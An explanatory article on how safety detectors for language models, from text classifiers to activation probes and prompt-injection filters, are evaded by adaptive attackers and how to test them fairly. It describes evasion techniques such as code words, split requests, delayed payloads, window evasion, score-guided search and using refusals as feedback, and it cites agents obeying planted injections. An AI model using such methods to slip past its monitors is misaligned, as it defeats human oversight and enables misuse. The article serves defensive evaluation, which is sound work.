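# Adaptive attacks on AI safety detectors, and how to test a detector against them

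## What safety detectors read and how attackers adapt to them

A safety detector is a classifier that scores an interaction with a language model for harm and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request so that the model answers anyway. The detector is a second line of defence, usually for a narrow subject where an accurate answer could do serious damage, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. A flag may block the answer, stop it halfway, or send the exchange to a slower and more careful check.

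Some attackers will study the detector as well as the model. They learn roughly how the detector works and change the attack until it no longer flags the attack. How well a detector resists these attackers depends first on what it reads.

### Text classifiers

The simplest arrangement uses an input classifier, which reads the user's prompt, and an output classifier, which reads the model's answer, often while the model is still producing it. Both are usually smaller language models that the developer has trained to recognise harmful content.

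This pair can miss harm that lies in the connection between prompt and answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes attackers in the company's own testing who had the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". An output classifier then reads harmless-looking text about food flavorings. Other attackers scattered a harmful request across harmless-looking pieces of a long prompt and had the model reassemble it, which defeats a classifier that looks for the request in one place.

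An exchange classifier reads the output together with its input, and checks again as each new batch of tokens (words or pieces of words) arrives. Reading the prompt too makes the code word much easier to spot. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared the two designs by paying people to attack them. The attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the pair of input and output classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate was less than half the pair's, but with only two vulnerabilities found, much of the difference could be luck. It also used about 50% more compute.

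### Activation probes

An activation probe is a small detector trained on a language model's activations instead of text. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes as it processes a token, and that the next layer takes as input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini.

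The plainest version is the linear probe. Write xₜ for the activations at token t. Training on labelled examples produces a list of weights w, one for each activation, and a single number b. The score at each token is

sₜ = w · xₜ + b

where the dot means: multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. A text of n tokens gives n scores, and the detector needs one. The rule that turns many scores into one is called pooling, and the simplest pooling rule is the mean:

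S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

The detector flags the text if S is greater than a threshold τ. Suppose four tokens score −2, −1, 3 and 4. The mean is 1, so a threshold of 0.5 produces a flag and a threshold of 1.5 does not. Papers often use a function to squeeze S between 0 and 1, which changes the threshold's value but not which texts it can separate. Other pooling rules give more weight to the highest-scoring stretch, which matters a lot once an attacker chooses where to put the harmful part.

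Probes add little computation because they reuse activations that the model already computes to answer. The only extra work is the probe's own multiplying and adding. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, roughly twenty thousand times as many. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that probes used around a million times less computation than mid-sized language-model monitors that performed about as well. With either saving, a developer can run a probe on every token of every conversation and use the larger classifier only on the few conversations that look suspicious.

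Whether probes are also harder to fool is less settled. Anthropic argues that they are, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output far more easily than its internal representations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, suggest that a probe might do worse than a separate classifier when attacked directly, because it is built into the model under attack, but they had not tested this. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) tested such attacks in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* and found that attackers with enough access to the model and the probe could often get past the probe. Anthropic's claim therefore applies, at best, to attackers with little access.

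### Counting what a detector catches

If a detector is tested on 100 harmful interactions and 10,000 benign ones, with its threshold set to flag 1% of the benign ones, the results might look like this.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| Benign | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The counts are invented, but the rates are close to those of a real linear probe on Llama-2, an older open model from Meta. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested that probe on twelve families of published jailbreaks.

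Recall is the share of harmful interactions that the detector flags, here 36 out of 100, or 36%. The false positive rate is the share of benign interactions that it flags, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Evaluating a detector always requires both, because one that flags everything has perfect recall but also a 100% false positive rate.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model completes the harmful task and the detector does not stop it. It can't be calculated from the table alone, because an attack that the detector missed may still have failed. If the model refused or gave an unusable answer in 24 of the 64 missed cases, then 40 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The attack success rate would be 40%, even though the detector missed 64% of the attacks.

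The limit on false alarms needs to be as strict as 1% because nearly all real traffic is benign. If 100 interactions in a million are harmful, the detector in the table would catch 36 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. If each flag blocks an answer, about 10,000 legitimate questions would go unanswered. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their probes, they weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Bailey and colleagues think a detector that rejected 10% of benign requests would rarely be deployed, and that many uses need a rate below 1%.

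### Why AUROC can mislead

Research papers often report a different number, the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful interaction gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

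AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but a deployed detector has one, and a detector with a high AUROC can still miss most or all attacks at its threshold. Suppose a detector gives its highest scores to questions from chemistry students, which make up 5% of benign traffic, and scores every harmful interaction just below those questions and above all other benign traffic. A random harmful interaction then outranks a random benign one 95% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.95. But a threshold that flags only 1% of benign traffic has to fall among the students' scores, above every harmful interaction, so recall at that threshold is zero.

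Something close to this happens in practice. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, trained a probe to predict whether an AI agent would carry out malicious instructions hidden in the results of its tools. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92. At a threshold fixed in advance for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent did so in at least one of ten attempts. (Gao had wanted at least 40 such cases and marks the result as short of support, but none out of 38 is hard to explain away.)

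The results from Tehabsim and colleagues are less extreme and broader. The Llama-2 probe used for the table has an average AUROC of 0.950 and recall of 36% at a 1% false positive rate, rising to 71% at 5%. Of four detectors that read model internals, tested on four models, none averaged more than 41.6% recall at a 1% false positive rate. Choosing a detector by AUROC can even mean choosing one that catches fewer attacks at a low false positive rate. On Llama-3, a detector called MTK had a higher AUROC than the linear probe (0.962 against 0.938), but at a 1% false positive rate it caught only 17% of attacks, compared with 42% for the linear probe.

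Recall at a single false positive rate can be a poor guide because a small change in that rate can shift recall sharply. In one case in the same study, MTK's recall on a family of attacks rose from 11% to 100% as the false positive rate moved from 5.4% to 7.6%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues consider single-point recall too noisy for comparing designs, so they average recall over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, spaced to give the low rates enough weight. That seems right for choosing between prototypes. The operator of a detector in service still has to report its recall at the threshold in use, and adding recall at two or three nearby false positive rates shows whether a small change in threshold would alter the result sharply.

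Fixing the false positive rate and reporting recall is also more practical than the reverse. The defender has plenty of benign traffic and can set the threshold from that alone, by scoring a large sample and choosing the threshold that 1% of it exceeds. Bailey and colleagues note that the defender may have no comparable sample of future attacks, and without one cannot set a threshold to achieve a given recall.

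The benign sample must resemble real use. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for 5% false positives on a tidy collection of written instructions, but at that threshold it flagged between 12% and 27% of prompts from real users, depending on the model. The false positive rate also depends on what counts as one interaction. Gao calculates that if a detector checks a benign task ten times, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, about 40% of benign tasks will set it off at least once, assuming the checks are independent.

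### The attacker's two goals

An attack succeeds only if the model completes the harmful task and the detector does not flag it. Bailey and colleagues describe this for probes, where the activations must look ordinary and still lead the model to the behaviour the attacker wants. The same two conditions apply to detectors that read text.

Either goal is easy to achieve alone. An attacker can always get a low score by asking for something harmless, such as a cake recipe. An attacker who repeatedly rewords a harmful request may get a low score only because the request is no longer harmful, and an evaluator who looks only at the score will count this as a successful attack. An evaluator who looks only at the model's answer will count a full, harmful answer as a success even if the detector would have blocked it.

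The goals also conflict to some degree, because disguising a request makes it harder for the model to work on. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured this on very difficult science questions, using two attacks that break up the request and disguise the answer. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% correctly when asked normally, 49% under one attack and 32% under the other. This helps the defender somewhat, since an attacker who gets past the detector may receive a bad answer. But the gap between 49% and 32% suggests that a patient attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less. The conflict also doesn't always protect the defender. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), an attacker with full access to the model and the probe cut the probe's recall by about half while the model kept complying.

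### Three ways to adapt

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker changes in response to a particular detector's design or behaviour. The jailbreaks in *Beyond AUROC* came from published collections, and nobody had tuned them against the detectors, so the low recall figures above are for non-adaptive attacks.

Three kinds of adaptive attack have convenient names, which come from Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*. (Only the names are of use here. Mitra later found errors in the evaluation code and says the paper's experimental results are not supported.)

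- A **delayed payload** puts the harmful content after a benign opening.
- **Window evasion** makes the stretch of text that the detector reads look benign, wherever that stretch lies.
- **Probe-aware search** tries many variants of an attack and keeps those with the lowest detector score; where the detector is not a probe, the name is detector-aware search.

A spam filter illustrates the differences. If the filter reads only the first five lines of each message, a sender can delay the payload by writing ten lines about the weather before the advertisement, and the filter misses it. If the owner then changes the filter to read only the last five lines, this no longer works because the advertisement is at the end. A sender who finds out about the change can use window evasion, moving the advertisement up and closing with the weather.

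If the owner then has the filter read the whole message, neither trick works in its simple form. But a sender who has a copy of the filter can write fifty versions of the advertisement, run them through it, and send the one with the lowest spam score. The sender can do this without understanding how the filter works, provided that the chosen version still sells the product.

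## Why a fixed set of attacks overstates robustness

The easiest way to test a detector is to run a few hundred known attacks and count how many succeed. A fixed attack set is a list of attacks written before the detector existed, or without regard to it. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), most security evaluations of AI agents still use a fixed attack strategy.

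A detector usually performs better on a fixed set of attacks than it will against someone trying to get past it.

1. A fixed set is a sample of past attacks, most of which people wrote for other systems.
2. Developers train or tune their detectors on similar attacks.
3. An attacker who adapts will look for attacks that the detector misses, and use those.
4. So the average success rate over the set is not the rate this attacker will achieve, and is probably much lower.

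Suppose the set holds 100 attacks and two of them succeed. The evaluator reports an attack success rate of 2%, which gives every attack equal weight. But an attacker who finds one of the two successful attacks, and can reuse it for other harmful tasks, has no reason to send the 98 that fail and may succeed nearly every time.

Reporting each attack's success rate separately can overstate robustness even without new attacks. Suppose five attacks each succeed on two of ten harmful tasks, and no two of them succeed on the same task. Each attack has a success rate of 20%, but an attacker who picks the right one for each task succeeds on all ten. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), a study of image classifiers, therefore recommends taking the best attack for each test case and averaging those results. Anyone with a fixed set can make this correction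 with almost no extra work, but it still leaves out attacks that nobody has written yet.

### What detectors learn from past attacks

A fixed set consists of past attacks, some of which may fail because the model now resists them. Crediting the detector for those failures overstates its robustness.

In AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, an AI agent does chores such as paying bills and answering messages. Some of the emails, web pages and documents it reads contain instructions planted by an attacker other than the user, which is called prompt injection. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the benchmark's standard attack against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, and it succeeded 0.3% of the time. Any detector added to that agent would show a success rate near zero against this attack, even a detector that never flags anything. Reporting the success rate both with and without the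 detector shows how little of the result is due to the detector.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) adds some evidence, for activation probes, that detectors learn the attacks in their benchmarks. Fomin trained linear probes on 18 public collections of prompts, about 105,000 prompts in all. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts. When Fomin instead left one whole collection out of training and tested the probe on it, repeating this for each collection, the AUROC fell to 0.912. On three other models it fell by 0.08 to 0.165.

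The drop was much larger for some collections than for others. HarmBench is a standard list of harmful requests, and a probe trained on all the other collections flagged only 43% of them, at a threshold that also flagged 6.8% of benign prompts.

A likely explanation for the gap is that the probes partly learned to recognise the collections. Eleven of the collections were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe could do well by learning that anything formatted like an Enron email is safe. The activations did contain this information, since a separate classifier identified a prompt's collection from them 89% of the time. But removing the 14 most suspicious features from one probe hardly changed its AUROC, so Fomin doesn't claim that those particular shortcuts cause the gap.

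Detectors that read text show similar drops, though the evidence is less clear. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate detector on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks, fell from 91.0% accuracy on those prompts to 33.8% on 145 newly written ones. The public prompts may have been in its training data, but the new prompts were also harder because they placed their requests in professional contexts. The comparison can't separate the two effects.

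*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop. A detector from the company Protect AI got a perfect score on a test set that overlapped with public data, but scored zero on a collection it had not seen, correctly flagging nothing. The zero is weaker evidence against the detector than it seems, because the detector is designed to find injected instructions, not plain harmful requests. Fomin also found that it caught no plain harmful requests, and that it caught only 8% even of indirect prompt injections, which it is meant to detect.

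Nobody in these tests was trying to evade the detector, and HarmBench was written without knowledge of Fomin's probes. The losses come only from unfamiliar inputs, and Fomin says that a probe with a small loss could still be vulnerable to attacks designed to evade it.

The argument depends mostly on the remaining premise, that an attacker can find what a detector misses. This premise could be false if the detector's blind spots are rare or hard to find, or if they include only inputs that no longer work as attacks. Researchers have been testing the premise for nearly ten years, at first on image classifiers.

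### Earlier results from image classifiers

An adversarial example is an image altered so that a classifier mislabels it, though a person sees no difference. By 2017 several groups had proposed detectors for such images. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors and evaded each one with an attack designed for it.

One of the ten detectors resembles an activation probe because it read the inner layers of the classifier it protected. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that it caught 99% of examples from two simple attacks. The best version they could train caught 81% of examples from a stronger attack that still ignored the detector, but it also flagged 28% of ordinary images. It failed completely against an attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector. Testing it on only the two simple attacks would therefore have overstated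 its robustness.

Another method relied on a statistical difference between altered and ordinary images that was specific to its test images, which were handwritten digits with black borders. Ordinary digits had border pixels of exactly zero, and altered ones usually didn't. The difference disappeared on colour photographs, and an attacker who knew about it could have left the borders unchanged.

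Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, all of which their developers claimed could withstand an attacker with full access. Seven of them interfered with the gradient, which shows an attacker how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. The usual attacks follow the gradient, so they failed, and the defences looked robust. Athalye and colleagues then used attacks that worked around the interference, and defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. A defence that trained the classifier on newly optimised attacks did better. Attacks on it sometimes succeeded, but not often enough to contradict its developers' claims.

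By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, almost all of which had been through such a test. Many developers had taken an attack that broke an earlier defence and run it unchanged on the new one, and an attack reused this way is part of a fixed set, even if it was originally adaptive.

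This history doesn't settle the question for language models. An attacker can change a pixel slightly in exactly the direction of the gradient, but words change in discrete steps, and gradient attacks on text are still unreliable. For a few years, this made it reasonable to hope that text would be easier to defend than images.

### Twelve language-model defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested that hope on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*). Four of the defences were detectors. The others gave the model protective instructions, trained it to resist attacks, or planted a hidden signal that an injection would disturb.

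"The Attacker Moves Second" tested each defence with the method judged most likely to break it, without a tight limit on computing power. The methods ranged from automated search to a public contest with cash prizes. The paper used each defence's original benchmark where possible, and successful attacks were checked by hand to make sure they had not merely fooled the scoring. Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but under adaptive attack the rate was above 90% for most of them.

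An automated search attacked the four detectors, with access to the detector's confidence score and decision after each attempt. The attack success rate passed 90% against Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and reached 71% against PIGuard. Many of the successful injections read like routine office messages and contained no obvious attempt to override the user. A detector could catch them only by also flagging many genuine office messages, and Nasr and colleagues note that these detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defences.

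The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is clearest for two defences that are not detectors. Spotlighting marks off trusted text from untrusted text. The fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against it about 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. On the same benchmark, the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, rose from 2% to 96%.

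Nasr and colleagues warn that their numbers are not necessarily comparable across defences, since the benchmarks and attacks differed. PIGuard's 71% is therefore weak evidence that it is more robust than the other three detectors. The percentages also don't predict attack success rates in deployment, where few attackers have this much skill, computing power and feedback. They do show that the original tests missed attacks that determined people could find.

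It is less clear how far this extends to other detectors. In their paper on Google's activation probes, Kramár and colleagues cite the study as evidence that static defences remain brittle. But three of the four detectors were small text classifiers and the fourth is proprietary, so the study provides little direct evidence about probes. The case against probes rests on other work, such as the attacks by Bailey and colleagues and the inner-layer detector from 2017. By contrast, the people Anthropic paid to attack its classifiers also adapted their attacks, and they very rarely found a serious vulnerability. They had a harder task, because they needed a long and accurate answer to a dangerous question, whereas an injection may need only one wrong action from an agent. Adaptive attacks therefore don't defeat every detector, but testing against a fixed set of attacks can't show which ones they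 will defeat.

### Follow-ups in 2026

Ma and colleagues object that people often helped produce the attacks in the 2025 study, which makes those attacks neither reproducible nor practical at scale. In their alternative, AutoDojo, a language model adapts the attacks. It proposes an injection and revises it over six rounds, and the only feedback it gets is how many times the injection succeeded. It has no access to a detector's score or to information about which defence is in place.

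Even this modest attacker succeeded noticeably more often than the fixed attack. These are the attack success rates against four defences, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

The fixed attack inflated some defences' results more than others, so it wasn't useful for choosing between them. A buyer who relied on it would pick PIGuard, which stopped it every time. Under adaptive attack, PIGuard did worse than Protect AI's detector and far worse than DRIFT, a system that limits which actions the agent may take.

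The results for PIGuard and Protect AI also disagree with those of Nasr and colleagues, who had more success against Protect AI. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because the agents, feedback and search all differed, but the disagreement is a good reason not to rank detectors by a single adaptive test either. Both detectors also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless material it needed. Some of their apparent security may come from leaving the agent too little material to work with.

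The rise was small in some cases. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, adapting the attack raised its success rate against PIGuard from zero to only 4.6%. Several defences that restrict the agent's actions, instead of judging whether a text looks malicious, remained largely effective. Rewording an injection doesn't help if the agent has no permission to follow it. But AutoDojo is a fairly weak attacker. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a stronger test for defences of this type and describes the outcome as still unknown.

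The adaptive attack succeeded against PIGuard 28% of the time overall, but the rate depended heavily on the user's request. It was 17% when the user had spelled out exactly what the agent should do, and 54% when the user had left the choice of action to whatever the agent read, as in "do everything on my to-do list". In the second case an injection doesn't have to look like an instruction, because it can pass for one more item on the list. An attacker who can guess where agents read such lists will plant injections there and succeed more often than the overall rate suggests.

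He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, averaged the success rate of the most successful attack against each of several defences. On one model, the average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. This gap probably exaggerates the effect of adapting, because the two kinds of attack were tested on different sets of cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but to save money the adaptive attacks ran on only 40, taken from a subset chosen for being vulnerable.

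*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) suggests that a fixed result deserves the most suspicion when the attack rarely succeeds. The study tested about ten defences on each of two web agents, and adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average. For most defences, the fixed attack had already succeeded at least 87% of the time, so the change was small. The large increases came where the fixed attack had looked weak. Against a defence called SnapGuard, for example, success on one agent rose from 15.9% to 80.6%. A defence is poor if a fixed attack gets through most of the time, and further testing will rarely change that conclusion. But when a fixed attack nearly always fails, the defence might be excellent or the attack might just be wrong for it.

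### Objections

If most real attackers copy a jailbreak from a forum, try it twice and give up, then a fixed set of copied jailbreaks roughly represents what the operator will face, and testing against an attacker with a research laboratory's budget is a distraction. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, saying that detectors are still useful because they block some unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), on stopping competitors from copying a model through its answers, likewise asks evaluators to base an attacker's budget on realistic capabilities.

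The objection is right about averages. Let q be the share of attempts that come from adaptive attackers, f the success rate of fixed attacks and a the success rate of adaptive ones. The overall rate is

(1 − q) · f + q · a

With f at 2% and a at 90%, the overall rate is 2.9% if one attempt in a hundred is adaptive, and 10.8% if one in ten is. For a detector that filters insults or spam, 2.9% may be all the operator needs to know. But a detector for biological weapons most needs to stop the people who would put in weeks of work, and they succeed nine times in ten even when the overall rate is 2.9%.

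Last year's fixed set of attacks no longer represents even lazy attackers, because they copy working jailbreaks that others have published since. Adapting an attack also takes less work than it used to. AutoDojo needs six rounds of revision and access to a commercial language model, so even someone unwilling to write an attack by hand could use it. An operator who wants to know how a detector handles lazy attackers should collect recent attempts from real traffic, rather than rely on a benchmark that the detector's developer has probably trained on.

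**Fixed sets are repeatable.** Two laboratories can run the same 500 attacks on two detectors and compare the results, and one laboratory can run them before and after an update. Adaptive attacks are not repeatable in this way, because different attackers find different weaknesses, as does the same attacker on a different day. A fixed set is the right tool for checking that an update has not made a detector worse, since it can reveal attacks that the detector used to catch and now misses, without the need for a skilled attacker.

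A fixed set of attacks can't show that a detector has improved, because the developer may have trained it on the set. AutoDojo partly avoids this problem by keeping the procedure fixed and letting the attacks vary. But its developers also released a library of finished injections, and anyone who tests against the library without running the procedure is using a fixed set again. Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. That now looks too strong, given how much a language model achieved in six rounds, but when an automatic attack fails, a person might still find one that works.

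**Failing to break a detector never proves that it is robust, even when the test is adaptive.** One of the ten methods Carlini and Wagner studied ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off, and flagged images on which the answers varied. The method still detected 60% of the altered images from their first attack designed for it. They worked out why the search was failing, changed its objective, and then succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the method would still have looked fairly robust.

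*RAISED* (2026), which proposes a way of training agents to resist injections, handles the same situation well. The paper tested its model with an existing adaptive attack, but the attack's search made no progress because it received no signal about which attempts were better. The paper states that a failed search is not evidence of robustness, leaves those runs out of its results, and limits its claim to fixed attacks.

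Some researchers think that this standard is unfair to people who build defences. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) points out that an attack counts as a success if it breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions, while a defence has to hold across many models and attackers. The complaint is partly fair as a criticism of which papers get published, but most of the imbalance comes from the problem itself. As Athalye and colleagues put it, an attacker needs only one way through, while a defender has to show that there is none. No finite test can show that, so a developer does better to make a narrower claim about how often attackers succeeded when they tried hard to get past the detector with a stated amount of knowledge, time and feedback.

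## Choosing the attacker: knowledge, feedback, budget and method

Such a claim needs a description of the attacker, which security researchers call a threat model. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute asks developers to specify the attackers they have in mind, and their assumptions about them, when they first set out what a safeguard should achieve. For a detector, this means specifying how much the attackers know about it, what they see after each attempt, what budget they have and how they search for attacks. These choices can change the result by tens of percentage points. The evaluator should write them down before the test, before anyone knows which choices would make the detector look good.

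### Knowledge

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows its complete design, as long as the key is secret. Secrets leak, and an army can change a key quickly but may need years to replace a whole system. Cryptographers call this rule Kerckhoffs's principle, and they normally assume an attacker who knows everything except the key.

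This assumption is often realistic for detectors. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* that Anthropic and OpenAI have published descriptions of their classifiers, and that anyone can download the most widely used open detectors.

An ordinary detector also has nothing that works like a key. A probe's weights may be secret, but an attacker who knows the method can train another probe on similar data, and the two will probably make similar mistakes. Aremu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They first ran an automated search for prompts that drew harmful answers, without trying to evade a detector, and a probe missed 75% of those answers at a 1% false positive rate. They then made the search also evade a second, separately trained probe. The original probe, which the search had never used, missed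 93% of the resulting harmful answers.

Their remedy is to give the detector a key. They retrain the model so that harmful answers push its activations in a secret, randomly chosen direction, and the detector checks for that direction. An attacker who knows everything except the direction can only develop attacks on a copy that uses a different one. These attacks evaded the real detector 37% of the time, which is the basis for the paper's headline claim that a key more than halves evasion. But the search that ignored the detector evaded it 68% of the time, and an attacker can use whichever attack works better. The fairer comparison is therefore 68% for the keyed detector against 93% for the ordinary probe, which is still an improvement, but a much smaller one.

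Nasr and colleagues measured how much another defence, MELON, depended on attackers not knowing how it worked. MELON protects agents from injected instructions by running the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions, they probably came from something it read, so MELON flags them. This works best if attackers don't know about the second run, but MELON's developers had already published the method. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, an automated search succeeded in 76% of cases with no information about the defence, and in 95% when it had the paper and the implementation. That information therefore cut the share of cases MELON stopped from 24% to 5%.

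Testers should know at least what a real attacker could find out. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe how a developer might argue that its safeguards keep the risk of misuse low. They ask for testers with at least as much access and information as real attackers. If the developer plans to describe the detector publicly at launch, the testers need that description before launch.

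The attacker in a test may not need the detector's weights. Unless the detector is public, someone who has them is probably an insider or a thief. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats insiders as a separate kind of attacker and lists different defences against them, such as audit logs and separation of duties. An evaluator can reasonably leave insiders out of the main test, as long as they disclose this when reporting the results.

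An attacker with enough hardware can run an open model without a detector, so evasion matters most on closed models. Attackers who want to practise in private against a closed model have to use a different model, and what they learn carries over imperfectly. Attacks that Aremu and colleagues developed on Mistral-7B got a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B only 12% to 32% of the time, even with no detector.

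### Feedback

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access, and Aremu and colleagues study a fourth, in which the attacker learns nothing from the deployed detector.

| Feedback | What the attacker sees | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | How each small change would affect the score, and everything inside the model | Insiders, thieves, or anyone if the model and detector are public |
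| Score | A number for each attempt | Customers of a detector that reports its confidence |
| Flag | Whether the system blocked the attempt | Any user of a system that blocks what it flags |
| Nothing | Only the model's answer | Users of a system that flags silently |

An attacker can learn a lot from a plain flag. A spammer without a copy of the filter can still send fifty versions of an advertisement to their own inbox and see which ones arrive. An attacker can use visible refusals from an AI system in the same way, even if they come without a reason, by dropping the versions of a request that are refused and building on those that get an answer. This feedback is somewhat unreliable, because the attacker can't always tell whether the detector blocked the answer or the model refused by itself.

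A score is more useful to an attacker than a flag because it shows progress. If the detector flags all fifty versions, the attacker has learned little, whereas the scores might show that one version came close to passing. Nasr and colleagues say that with only success or failure to go on, their search would have been little better than guessing, so they had a second language model rate each attempt from 1 to 10. An attacker who can't see the detector's score can use a similar rating as a rough substitute. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated attack on deployed classifiers that needed only the flag, though it set off a great many flags and ran on accounts exempt from bans.

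Blandfort and Graham (2025), in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, show how quickly an attacker can learn from feedback. They asked GPT-5 to write high-stakes conversations, meaning ones where serious harm could follow, that an activation probe would miss. After each batch, they told it which conversations had succeeded and briefly why. GPT-5 had no access to gradients and received no extra training. The probe missed 8% of the conversations in the first batch and 64% in the second half of the run. The same procedure raised false alarms from 20% to 88%.

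These figures aren't attack success rates, because GPT-5 wrote both sides of each conversation and never had to get a model to do anything harmful. Another language model judged which conversations were really high-stakes, and Blandfort and Graham disagreed with some of its decisions. For example, it counted a customer's trouble updating a mailing address as high-stakes because an investment account was involved. But the same model judged every conversation, so most of the rise from 8% to 64% probably comes from the feedback. A test that gave each attacker only one attempt wouldn't have shown this rise.

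Attackers can sometimes buy better feedback than the deployed system gives them. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) studies Jev, a commercial model that developers place in front of or behind an AI assistant to judge messages. The weakest attacker in the study sees only what the assistant's system does with each message. A stronger one buys direct access to Jev and practises on it, at $0.042 per million tokens. At that price, a million attempts of 500 tokens each cost $21, and none of them appears in the logs of the system under attack. An evaluator should check whether the detector is for sale before assuming that attackers see only whether a message is flagged.

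An operator could hide the flag by letting the answer through and reviewing it later. This removes the attacker's immediate feedback but also releases the harmful answer, so it suits cases where a single answer does little damage and harm builds up over many conversations. If the operator later bans the attacker, the attacker still learns that something went wrong, but more slowly and without knowing which attempt led to the ban.

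### Budget

A budget can limit queries, computing power, working hours and accounts. Researchers disagree about whether a test should limit computing power at all.

Nasr and colleagues think a test shouldn't limit the attacker's computing budget. They tested whether each defence could be broken, and deliberately didn't study how hard it was. Security researchers usually work this way. Breaking a good cipher would take more computation than current technology can deliver, and no detector offers comparable protection. Nasr and colleagues don't think a detector provides meaningful security if a cluster of graphics chips can defeat it in a day. A generous budget also has a practical benefit, because a developer can make almost any detector look robust by ending the test early.

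The drawback is that nearly every detector fails against an unlimited attacker, so the test can't help an operator choose between two of them. Nor does it say whether either would stop the people the operator is worried about. Clymer and colleagues consider a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and ask how much time the safeguards would cost this person. Suppose the novice would make Q harmful requests a day. Completing r requests takes r/Q days without safeguards, and with them it takes

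r/Q + E(r)

days, where E(r) is the time spent getting past the safeguards. A project that needs 60 requests at 3 a day takes 20 days. If evasion adds 100 days, the project takes 120, and many people will give up first. How many is a matter for expert judgement, and Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. The AI Security Institute, whose staff contributed to this work, describes the result as a picture of how much safeguards slow down bad actors.

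Bans account for much of that time, but they are awkward to test. If the developer keeps banning its own testers, the testers spend less time looking for weaknesses and the results become erratic. Clymer and colleagues suggest leaving the testers' accounts open, telling them when they would have lost one, and adding to their score the time needed to replace it, which a separate team measures. A tester who finds an attack in 20 hours but would have lost six accounts, each taking 5 hours to replace, would score 50 hours.

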